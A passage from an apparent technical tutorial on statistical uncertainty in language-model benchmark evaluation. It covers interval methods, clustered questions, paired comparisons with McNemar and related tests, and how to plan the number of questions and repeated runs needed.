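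Agent benchmarks may also be used to compare the underlying models, regardless of the software that runs them. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how reliably agent benchmarks rank their entries, on a scale where 1 means a ranking free of noise. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems (a model with its particular agent software), but 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves, because some models work better with some agent software. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the model figures by at most about 0.10, because most of these benchmarks had results from only two or three agent systems, and more tasks can't make up for that.

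### When the normal approximation fails

The interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the *central limit theorem*, which says that the average of many independent marks approximately follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. It also uses the observed accuracy in place of the true one. Both approximations work badly when there are few questions or when the accuracy is close to 0% or 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues used a simulation to measure how often the 95% interval contains the true accuracy. They drew true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 artificial sets of marks for each accuracy and benchmark size. With 100 questions, the intervals missed the true value 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, and they missed it more often with fewer questions. Intervals from the *bootstrap*, which draws new sets of marks at random from the observed ones and measures the spread of their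 averages, also contained the true value too rarely.

The interval fails worst when a method gets every question right or every question wrong, because its width is then zero, as it is after one success in one run. Perfect scores are not rare for strong methods. A method with a true accuracy of 98% gets all 100 questions right about 13% of the time.

The Wilson interval from the previous section also works for a whole benchmark. For an observed accuracy $\hat p$ on $n$ questions, with $z = 1.96$, its two ends are

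$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For method A, with $\hat p = 0.62$ and $n = 200$, the centre is 0.6296/1.0192 = 0.618 and the half-width is 0.0680/1.0192 = 0.067, so the interval goes from 55.1% to 68.4%. The centre is slightly closer to 50% than the observed accuracy, and this shift grows as $n$ shrinks.

A Bayesian interval starts from a *prior*, a distribution describing what the evaluator believes about the accuracy before seeing any results. If all accuracies from 0 to 1 are equally likely under the prior, then after $S$ right answers out of $n$ the updated distribution, or *posterior*, is $\text{Beta}(1+S,\ 1+n-S)$. The interval is the middle 95% of the posterior. Given the prior, the accuracy lies inside this interval with 95% probability. Many people wrongly interpret an ordinary confidence interval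 the same way.

| Right answers | Normal | Wilson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 of 200 | 55.3% to 68.7% | 55.1% to 68.4% | 55.1% to 68.4% |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 76.2% to 98.8% |
| 25 of 25 | 100% to 100% | 86.7% to 100% | 86.8% to 99.9% |
| 0 of 41 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.6% | 0.1% to 8.4% |

GPT-6-Astra's perfect score on 25 engineering questions, from the previous section, is thus compatible with a true accuracy of 87%. A method that solves none of the 41 private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier might still solve one in twelve similar problems.

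For an ordinary score on 200 questions, the three intervals are almost the same. Bowyer and colleagues decline to give a number of questions above which the normal interval is safe, because it depends on the case. Wang accepts it above about 100. The disagreement matters little in practice, because the Wilson and Beta intervals each take one line of code and are no worse on large benchmarks. The Beta interval depends on its prior. Someone with good reason to expect a high accuracy could choose a prior that gives a narrower interval, but others might not accept that choice, so a uniform prior is easier to defend.

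### Questions that share a source

These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one text or several bugs from one code repository. A method that gets one question in a group right tends to get the others right too, so each further question from that group adds less information than an unrelated one would.

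Suppose the questions come in groups of $m$, and the marks of two questions in the same group have correlation $\rho$. A group's total then has variance

$$m\,p(1-p)\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. It multiplies the variance of the accuracy, and its square root multiplies the standard error. The factor is 1 when $\rho = 0$, so grouping doesn't change the standard error, and it rises to $m$ when $\rho = 1$, because a whole group then counts as a single question.

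Repeated runs on one question form such a group too. In the LeetCode experiment, five runs on 99 problems gave 495 marks per model and prompt. The median correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.744, so the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.744 = 3.98, and an interval for generalizing to other problems should be about 1.99 times as wide as the formula gives with $n = 495$. Zhou and colleagues measured a median factor of 2.05. For the fixed set of 99 problems, the interval with $n = 495$ was about twice as wide as it should be, because it included variation in difficulty between problems, which doesn't change from run to run.

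When groups differ in size, an evaluator can compute a *clustered standard error* directly from the marks. Miller gives the formula, in which $s_{i,c}$ is the mark on question $i$ of group $c$ and $\bar s$ is the accuracy:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)$$

The extra term sums over every pair of questions in the same group. A pair adds to the variance if both scores are above average or both are below, and subtracts from it if one is above and the other below. In results from Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, 1.10 times for RACE-H, another reading test, and 1.88 times for MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages.

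Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect by drawing benchmarks with the same number of questions from fewer and fewer sources. The questions came from GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each grade-school mathematics problem from a template. A small mathematics model answered each question 16 times, so prediction noise was low. Each row below describes 1,000 draws of 100 questions:

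| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score, in points | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

The ordinary interval was about equally wide in every row, so the evaluator could not have spotted the problem from it. With ten variants per template and a correlation of 0.74, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, so the 100 questions gave about as much information as 13 independent ones.

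The formula predicts that the spread grows by the square root of 7.7, or 2.8-fold, but it grew about 3.5-fold. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, whereas the draws with one variant per template used up a large share of a limited pool. This made their scores unusually stable, which is also why their intervals covered 99%. After allowing for the size of the pool, Qiu predicted a ratio of 3.49 from separate pilot questions and measured 3.52.

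Grouping by code repository matters much less than grouping by template. On SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 repositories, the correlation between tasks from the same repository was only about 0.037, but 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. Even a small correlation can have a large effect when groups are large. If the 12 repositories are treated as a sample of Python projects in general and each contributed about 42 tasks, the design effect for the full benchmark would be about 2.5, and the half-width at 50% accuracy would grow from 4.4 to about 7 points. The repositories actually differ greatly in size, which would increase the half-width further. Someone who only wants to know about bugs in these 12 projects can ignore this, so the dispute over fixed sets also applies to the sources of the tasks.

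A large design effect can come from differences in subject or difficulty rather than from shared sources. Qiu divided MATH-500, which has no source labels, into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. Drawing whole combinations at random inflated the spread almost as much as the formula predicted, and keeping the mix of subjects and difficulty levels fixed removed the inflation. Much of the repository effect on SWE-bench Verified also came from differences in difficulty, and the correlation fell to 0.012 after an adjustment for difficulty.

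Clustered standard errors need a fair number of groups to work. In simulations with grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that they gave intervals that were too narrow on small benchmarks. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own accuracy had the right coverage. Resampling whole templates raised the coverage in the last row of Qiu's table from 51% to 85%. When all 40 SWE-bench tasks came from one repository, resampling repositories gave an interval of zero width because every resample was the same.

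An evaluator with so few sources has to estimate $\rho$ from other data, such as earlier results on the same benchmark. Qiu estimated $\rho$ from a pilot and widened ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect, which restored their coverage of the true score to between 93% and 98%. For scores that counted a question as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, coverage with ten templates was only 76%, even with the widened intervals.

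## How can two methods be compared on the same questions?

In the running example, method A scored 62% on the 200 questions and method B scored 57%. Their 95% intervals overlap widely, but overlap is a poor way to judge A's lead. The intervals would overlap for any gap smaller than 13.6 points. If we test the scores as results on two unrelated sets of questions, a gap of 9.6 points is significant at the 5% level. If we account for both methods answering the same questions, a gap of about 6 points is enough. A's 5-point lead is too small by all three standards, but many published gaps lie between 6 and 13 points, where the conclusion can depend on which standard is used.

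### Why shared questions help

Suppose A takes this year's exam and B took last year's. If B scored higher, last year's questions may have been easier. Giving both the same exam rules out that explanation, because easy questions raise both scores and have little effect on the difference.

To put this into a formula, let $A$ and $B$ be the two methods' marks on a randomly drawn question, with averages $p_A$ and $p_B$. The variance of their difference is

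$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = E\big[\big((A-p_A)-(B-p_B)\big)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The last term comes from multiplying out the square. The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$, is the average of $(A-p_A)(B-p_B)$, and it is positive when the methods tend to succeed on the same questions. For marks of 0 and 1, it equals the share of questions that both methods got right minus $p_A p_B$.

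In the running example, both methods were right on 99 of 200 questions, so the covariance is 0.495 − 0.62 × 0.57 = 0.1416. The separate variances are 0.2356 and 0.2451. Ignoring the covariance gives a standard error of 4.9 points for the difference and a 95% interval from −4.6 to 14.6. Including it lowers the standard error to 3.1 points and narrows the interval to −1.2 to 11.2. This *paired comparison* needs no additional marks.

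The luck of individual runs adds nothing to the covariance, because A's lucky answers are independent of B's. As Miller points out, the gain comes entirely from agreement about which questions are hard. An evaluator who knows each score's standard error and the correlation between the marks can calculate the paired standard error directly:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(A,B)}$$

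If the standard errors are equal and the correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but with its numbers the variance should fall to 1/12, a reduction of one half.) The correlation in the running example is 0.59.

Pairing doesn't solve the problem of related questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared models ranked next to each other in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For most pairs, grouping the questions by subject made little difference. But the fourth-ranked model's lead of 6.6 points over the fifth came largely from particular subjects, which gave a design effect of 31.5. The evidence that this lead would carry over to other subjects is therefore much weaker than the number of questions suggests.

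### Only discordant questions show which method is better

On a single question, the difference $A-B$ can only be +1, −1 or 0. If $b$ questions went to A alone and $c$ to B alone, the average difference is $(b-c)/n$ and the average squared difference is $(b+c)/n$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2$$

With $b=25$, $c=15$ and $n=200$, this is 0.2 − 0.0025 = 0.1975, the same value as from the covariance.

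Questions that both methods solve or both fail add equally to the two scores, so they favour neither method, but they do affect the size of the gap in percentage points. Suppose the benchmark had another 1,000 questions that both methods solved. A would still lead by ten questions, and the 40 discordant ones would still be the only evidence about which method is better, but the lead would shrink from 5 percentage points to 0.8.

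### The sign test

If A and B were equally good, each discordant question would be equally likely to go to either of them. The *sign test* asks how surprising the observed split would be in that case. For right and wrong marks it is also called *McNemar's test*. A's 25 wins out of 40 are like 25 heads in 40 tosses of a fair coin, and the two-sided p-value is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=25}^{40}\binom{40}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{40} \approx 0.154$$

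A would have needed at least 27 of the 40 discordant questions for a p-value below 0.05.

*DRBENCHER* (2026) used McNemar's test to compare agents on 268 hard questions that required them to identify an entity, look up its properties and calculate with them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1%, Gemini Flash 18.4% and GPT-5.2 10.6%. Claude's lead over GPT-5.2 had a p-value below 0.001, but its lead over Gemini Flash had a p-value of 0.243, so the order of the top two models is uncertain.

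### Other tests, and where they disagree

The *paired z-test* divides the average difference by its paired standard error. For A and B this is 5/3.14 = 1.59, which gives a p-value of 0.11. The *paired bootstrap* resamples the questions, keeping A's and B's marks on each question together, and recalculates A's lead each time. The middle 95% of these leads run from about −1 to 11 points, and B is ahead in about 5% of the resamples.

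These methods nearly agree because they use nearly the same variance. Wang shows that the bootstrap reproduces the variance formula above, $(b+c)/n$ minus the squared lead. The sign test assumes that there is no real lead, so it leaves out the subtraction. For close methods the subtracted term is tiny. With many discordant questions, the sign test therefore reduces to

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

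which is 10/√40 = 1.58 in the running example.

The tests can disagree when there are few discordant questions. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains McNemar's test with an invented case of 20 tasks, in which a repair method fixes eight of the original method's failures and breaks one of its successes. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives two medical examples. In one, doctors checked 21 children for a sign of lung complications before and after a transplant. The sign appeared in seven children and disappeared in one. In the other, 16 of 161 cancer patients reached complete remission during a further treatment and six lost it.

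| Discordant split | Total pairs | Exact sign test | Mid-p test | $z$ formula | $z$ with correction | Paired z-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 15 | 200 | 0.154 | 0.117 | 0.114 | 0.155 | 0.112 |
| 16 to 6 | 161 | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| 8 to 1 | 20 | 0.039 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.046 | 0.006 |
| 7 to 1 | 21 | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.017 |

The *mid-p test* is the exact test, except that it counts only half the probability of the observed split. It still counts the full probability of more extreme splits. The correction in the sixth column subtracts 1 from the difference $|b-c|$, which brings the result of the $z$ formula close to that of the exact test.

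The exact test never gives more than 5% false alarms, but it usually gives far fewer, so it is more likely to miss real differences. Fagerland and colleagues calculated the false-alarm rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The average was 2.0% for the exact test, 3.5% for the mid-p test and 4.3% for the uncorrected $z$ formula. The mid-p test never exceeded 5% and the uncorrected $z$ formula never exceeded 5.4%, so Fagerland and colleagues recommend these two and advise against the exact test and the corrected $z$ formula. Software often uses the methods they advise against. For example, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that uses the exact test below 25 discordant questions and the corrected formula above that.

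The choice of test matters less on larger benchmarks. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions, all the tests had false-alarm rates within 1.1 points of 5%. With a target of 80% power, the exact and corrected tests typically reached 76% and the others 79%. Their p-values can still fall on opposite sides of 0.05. Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B were 0.46 points apart on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and the p-value was 0.049 from the $z$ formula and 0.054 from the exact test. The evidence is the same either way, so an evaluator should choose the test before seeing the marks.

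No test can make a comparison reliable when very few questions are discordant. If there are only five and all of them favor the same method, the exact two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. A significant result at the 0.05 level requires at least six discordant questions, however large the benchmark is.

### A Bayesian comparison

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that A is better than B, which a p-value does not. In Bowyer and colleagues' model, each method has a hidden score on every question and gets the question right if that score is above zero. The two methods' scores can be correlated. The priors treat all accuracies as equally likely and favour a positive correlation. A program draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from these priors, then weights each combination by how well it predicts the observed marks. In simulations with 3 to 100 questions, the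 resulting intervals for the difference had close to the right coverage, while the standard and bootstrap intervals were too narrow on the smallest benchmarks.

A simpler version needs no simulation. If every division of the questions among the four cells (both right, only A right, only B right, both wrong) is equally likely beforehand, A's share of the discordant questions has a Beta(26, 16) posterior distribution. The probability that this share is above one half, which would make A the better method, is 94%.

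That is almost the same evidence as a p-value of 0.15, although it sounds much stronger. With this prior, the remaining 6% is exactly half of the mid-p value of 0.117. The prior also treats lopsided and even splits as equally likely. Someone comparing two versions of the same prompt would expect a small difference, and a prior that reflected this would usually move the probability closer to 50%.

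### A rule of thumb for the paired variance

Wang found that the paired variance is predictable enough to estimate without the question-by-question marks. Suppose two methods have the same solve rate as each other on every question. They then differ only by luck, like two runs of one method, and under the Beta model from the second section they disagree on an expected share $p(1-p)$ of the questions. Each disagreement is a difference of +1 or −1, and these average out to zero, so the same share is also the variance of the difference. This gives Wang's rule:

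$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) \approx p(1-p) \approx \mathrm{Var}(A)$$

The standard error of the paired difference between two methods' scores is about the same as the standard error of one score. A lead is therefore significant if it exceeds the half-width of a single score's 95% interval, which is about 7 points for scores near 60% on 200 questions. An unpaired comparison has a per-question variance of about $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the methods' approximate accuracy, and pairing halves it.

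As the second section showed, the Beta model predicts more disagreement between two runs of one method than between A and B. Two runs of a method with 60% accuracy would also differ by ten or more questions about 17% of the time. A's lead of ten questions is therefore well within the range that two runs of a single method could produce.

Wang tested the rule on more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. On most benchmarks, the typical paired noise was close to the prediction, though chain-of-thought answers (those that include written reasoning) were an exception at low temperature. The plots include only pairs whose accuracies were within five standard errors of each other, because the order of the other pairs is clear. Wang's tentative explanation for the general agreement is that language models resemble one another because their developers use similar data and training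 methods.

In Kotawala's 40 comparisons among five small open models on four benchmarks, an unpaired design would have needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. This supports the factor of two on average, but the ratio ranged from 1.33 to 5.39.

The exceptions to the Beta model are also exceptions to the rule. Two methods that guess on a multiple-choice test disagree more often than the rule predicts, so they could easily look significantly different when they aren't. The rule can also be too cautious. Four of the nine neighbouring pairs on MMLU-Pro had correlations of 0.90 to 0.99, and at a correlation of 0.9 the paired variance is only a fifth of the rule's estimate. Correlations this high are possible only if the models' marks are nearly the same on every run, since independent luck would have lowered the correlation.

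The uncertainty in the gap between two methods depends on how often they disagree on individual questions, so a single error bar per row can't be right for every comparison in a table. Two versions of one model may agree on nearly every question while both disagree with a third model on many. A three-point gap could then be good evidence of a real difference between the two versions, while the same gap between either version and the third model could easily be due to chance.

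### What pairing and averaging achieve together

Averaging several runs reduces prediction noise, and pairing removes the data noise that the methods share. Wang shows the combined effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical pairs of models with 50% accuracy:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference, in points | Gap needed for p = 0.05, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 | 11 |
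| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4 | 8 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired and averaged over runs | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Under the Beta model, half of the unpaired variance is data noise and half is prediction noise, which explains the pattern. Averaging many runs removes the prediction noise and pairing removes most of the data noise, so either one alone lowers the gap from 11 points to 8. Doing both leaves only the small differences in how the two models' solve rates vary from question to question.

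An unpaired bootstrap couldn't distinguish two training methods on SWE-bench Verified. A paired bootstrap gave a $z$ of 1.7, or a p-value of about 0.09. When Wang also averaged each question's scores over five consecutive stages of training, $z$ rose to 3.5 and the p-value fell below 0.001. The two models had started from the same checkpoint, so the remaining data noise was about a sixth as large as the prediction noise. Averaging usually helps less when the models are unrelated.

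Averaging over many runs can detect differences that may be too small to matter. Wang imagines two models, one with a 60% chance of answering each true/false question correctly and the other with a 61% chance. With enough runs, that difference will be statistically significant. Yet a user who asks either model each question many times and takes the majority answer will get every question right.

### What totals alone can tell

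Most tables give only total scores, which aren't enough to calculate the p-value. With totals of 124 for A and 114 for B out of 200, the number of discordant questions could be anything from 10 to 162. If A solved everything that B solved and ten more, the exact p-value would be 0.002. If their successes overlapped as little as possible, A would win 86 discordant questions and B 76, for a p-value of 0.48.

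The reader can still run an unpaired test, which gives a p-value of 0.31 here. Bowyer and colleagues offer a Bayesian version for this situation, with a separate Beta posterior for each method's accuracy. It gives a probability of about 85% that A is better, compared with 94% when the discordant questions are known. The unpaired test is too cautious when the methods tend to succeed on the same questions. A paired test would then almost certainly confirm any significant difference it finds, but a nonsignificant result doesn't settle whether the methods differ.

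Chandrahas applied an unpaired test to the MMLU scores of nine models from the Llama 3 report. Even with 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o, were not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Some of these gaps might have been significant in a paired test.

Wang's rule often allows a more definite answer. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models once each on 413 legal questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at 42.9%, and GPT-5.5 was second at 40.0%, each with a standard error of 2.4 points. By the rule, the 2.9-point lead is only 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be luck. Of the twelve gaps between models next to each other in the ranking, only two are significant by either the unpaired test or the rule: Claude Sonnet 4.6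 over GLM-5.2, by 7.3 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview over Kimi K2.6, by 5.3.

The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about pairs with larger score gaps. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 30.8% and Qwen3.7-Max scored 25.2%. The unpaired p-value is 0.07, while the rule gives about 0.01. Gemini is probably better at these tasks, but a careful reader would check the questions on which the two models' results differ before relying on that, especially since this pair was picked from 78.

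### Baselines copied from another paper

All these calculations assume that the two methods faced the same conditions. Papers often break this assumption by running the new method themselves and copying the older method's score from another publication. The gap then has three parts:

$$\text{observed gap} = \text{real difference} + \text{effect of the setup} + \text{chance}$$

A p-value accounts only for chance, and a statistical program can't correct for differences in how the methods were evaluated. If B trailed by five points only because the other paper's program could not read some of its answers, the same gap on 20,000 questions would have a p-value near zero and would still be an artefact. Chandrahas makes the same point about the MMLU table, which doesn't show whether all nine scores came from one evaluation setup or from each developer's own report.

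The problem also arises when researchers run the baseline themselves but run it badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning (training by reward) for reasoning, several of which reported large gains from tiny or even random rewards. In most of them, the starting model's reported score was well below the score from its developers or from a standardised evaluation. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did under proper evaluation. Better answer parsing, the recommended temperature, a longer output limit or a few worked examples in the prompt could produce the same gains without training. The training may have mainly taught the models to give answers in the expected format.

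Some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples, while the papers had used none, so those comparisons weren't like for like either. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the criticism, but reply that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a simple change of prompt.

Hochlehnert and colleagues avoided the problem by re-evaluating models in a single standardised setup. They found that reinforcement learning methods produced modest gains at best and were prone to overfitting on small benchmarks such as AIME 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example solutions, kept its gains across benchmarks and model sizes. Researchers proposing a new method can make the same check by rerunning the baseline in their own setup and comparing the result with its official score. If the two scores differ by five points, a five-point gain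 over a copied baseline is weak evidence that the new method is better.

Publishing the scores for each question lets other people make the paired comparison. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) includes the raw scores of all 19 models on every question, so a reader can compare any two of them on an ordinary computer.

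## How many questions and repeated runs are needed?

Method A's five-point lead over method B on 200 questions was not significant, and a calculation beforehand would have shown that this was likely. If A really is five points better and the paired variance is 0.1975, as in the running example, a test on 200 questions has only about 36% power. Reaching the usual 80% takes about 620 questions. Small tests also inflate significant results. On 200 questions, an observed lead must exceed six points to be significant, so any significant lead would overstate a true lead of five.

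### The sample-size formula

Suppose the true gap between two methods is $\delta$, and the observed gap has standard error $S$. The evaluator calls a result significant if the observed gap exceeds $z_{\alpha/2}S$. Observed gaps scatter around $\delta$ in a bell curve with standard deviation $S$, so for 80% of them to clear that threshold, it has to lie $z_\beta S$ below $\delta$. This gives

$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,S, \qquad S^2=\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B}{n}$$

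Solving for $n$ gives Miller's formula for the number of independent questions:

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta}{\delta}\right)^2\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}\right)$$

- $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms when there is no real gap. For 5%, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96.
- $\beta$ is the accepted chance of missing a real gap of size $\delta$, so the power is $1-\beta$. For 80% power, $z_\beta$ is 0.84, and the squared sum is 7.85.
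- $\omega^2$ is the variance, from question to question, of the difference between the two methods' solve rates. It is the data noise that remains after pairing.
- $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the prediction variances of a single run, averaged over the questions.
- $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of runs of each method.

When each method is run once, the three variances add up to the paired variance $\mathrm{Var}(A-B)$ from the previous section. The formula can also be solved for the *minimum detectable difference* on a benchmark of fixed size.

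Miller's first example has no prediction noise and sets $\omega^2$ to 1/9. Detecting a three-point gap then takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The second example has 198 questions and adds a prediction variance of 1/6 for each method. Going from one run to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The slip noted in the previous section affects both examples. With $\omega^2$ at 1/12, the first example needs 727 questions, and the minimum detectable difference in the second falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points. The first example is also unusually favourable because most methods write out an answer and so have prediction noise. With $\omega^2$ still at 1/12, the second example's prediction variances and one run per method, detecting a three-point gap would take about 3,600 questions.

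The formula worked on real data. Kotawala used it to calculate how many questions were needed to compare three pairs of language models whose scores differed by 6.3 to 10.1 points, then drew that many questions at random 1,000 times for each pair. Between 80% and 83% of the draws gave a significant result.

Kotawala also describes the easy mistake of starting from the variance of one method's score and then reducing it to account for pairing. This gives about half the number of questions needed, because the difference between two scores includes the random variation in both. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, the shortcut gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028.

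When questions come in related groups, $n$ must be multiplied by the design effect, which an evaluator can estimate from earlier results, as Qiu did. For the pair of models compared on MMLU-Pro with a design effect of 31.5, this raised Kotawala's requirement from 432 questions to 13,621. Comparing many methods at once requires even more questions.

### Planning tables for a single run

Before any data exist, Wang's rule supplies the missing variance. Near 50% accuracy the paired variance is about 0.25, and near 90% it is about 0.09. For one run of each method and 80% power:

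| True gap, in points | Questions, accuracy near 50% | Questions, accuracy near 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 196 | 71 |
| 5 | 785 | 283 |
| 3 | 2,180 | 785 |
| 2 | 4,906 | 1,766 |
| 1 | 19,622 | 7,064 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed. Detecting a given gap takes fewer questions when accuracy is near 90%, but the same gap is also a larger relative difference in errors there. If two methods score 92.5% and 87.5%, the better one makes 40% fewer errors. The figure of 71 questions is also too low. A variance of 0.09 is compatible with a ten-point gap only if the better method gets every discordant question right, and 71 questions would contain about seven of those, too few for the normal approximation.

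Applied to the benchmarks from the first section, the same calculation gives the smallest gap that one run of each method would usually detect:

| Benchmark | Questions | Detectable gap near 50%, in points | Near 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 22.1 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 17.2 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| FrontierMath v2, Tiers 1–3 (private) | 285 | 8.3 | 5.0 |
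| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 4.4 | 2.7 |

(The dashes mark cases with too few discordant questions for the formula.)

Published gaps are often smaller than this. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, collected 171 results from nine papers on agents that improve their own prompts, skills or software. The proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and none of the results included a variance estimate.

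*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that the minimum detectable difference is not a significance threshold. On 200 questions with a paired variance of 0.25, an observed gap of 6.9 points is significant, but a true gap of 6.9 points would produce a significant result only half the time. Similarly, Gemma-7B's lead over Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.049), but Kotawala calculates that 80% power for a gap of that size would require about twice as many questions as HellaSwag has.

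Wang's rule gives the paired variance for a typical pair of methods, but some pairs differ greatly from this. Two versions of one system may disagree on only 5% of questions. With 500 questions, the smallest detectable gap between them is then 2.8 points, compared with 5.6 points for two methods that disagree on 20%. In the long-video study, adding extra evidence to a model's prompt changed whether the answer was right on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions. A three-point gain from this technique was therefore stronger evidence of improvement than a 3.5-point gain, on the same number of questions, from a different way of selecting video frames.

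The value of $\delta$ should be the smallest gap that would matter to whoever uses the result. Evaluators who instead use the gap from a first small test will plan too few questions. They usually follow up a test because its gap looked large, and luck probably contributed to that.

### How far repeated runs can go

Repeated runs shrink the prediction variances in the formula and leave $\omega^2$ alone. With unlimited runs, the detectable gap falls to a floor:

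$$\delta_{\min} = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2}{n}}$$

The height of the floor depends on how much of the paired variance is data noise. On MATH-500, Wang found that the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part, which puts data noise below a fifth of the variance. For the two models from a single checkpoint that Wang compared on SWE-bench Verified, the data part was only about a sixth of the prediction part, which makes data noise 1/37 of the variance. The table gives the detectable gap on 200 questions with a total paired variance of 0.25:

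| Runs of each method | Data noise is 1/2 of the variance | 1/5 | 1/37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Unlimited | 7.0 | 4.4 | 1.6 |

In the middle column, five runs give most of the benefit of repetition, but no number of runs would make a three-point gap between those methods reliably detectable on this benchmark. When the methods are closely related, as in the last column, a tenth run is still worthwhile.

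The last column also explains the gain from averaging five checkpoints in that comparison. The two variance components predict a rise in $z$ from 1.7 to 3.6, and the measured value was 3.5. Averaging had the same effect as increasing the benchmark from 500 tasks to about 2,100. The five checkpoints are slightly different models, so the result applies to that stretch of training and not to any single checkpoint.

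Repeated runs also help more on some questions than on others. If a method always solves a question, repeating it adds nothing. For a fixed total number of runs, the variance of the score is lowest when each question gets runs in proportion to $\sqrt{u(1-u)}$, where $u$ is the solve rate. Questions with solve rates of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 should get runs in a ratio of about 5 to 3 to 1. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) applies this idea by estimating each question's variance from a few pilot runs, then using an allocation program to distribute the remaining runs. Every question gets at least one fresh run, because two failures in a pilot don't prove that the solve rate is zero.

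How many runs an evaluator can save by running some questions more than others depends on the benchmark. Under the Beta model at 50% accuracy, an evaluator who knew every solve rate in advance would save only 19% of the runs. If a method's result never changed on 80% of the questions and it had a 50% chance of solving each of the rest, the evaluator could save 80%. Uneven runs reduce only prediction noise, so they don't lower the floor.

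### New questions or more runs?

A new question reduces both kinds of noise and another run reduces only one, so questions are the better purchase at equal prices. They rarely cost the same. Let $c_q$ be the cost of writing and checking one question, and $c_r$ the cost of running both methods on it once. A budget $B$ then pays for $n = B/(c_q+Kc_r)$ questions with $K$ runs each. With $\sigma^2=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2$, the variance of the estimated gap is

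$$\frac{(\omega^2+\sigma^2/K)(c_q+Kc_r)}{B}$$

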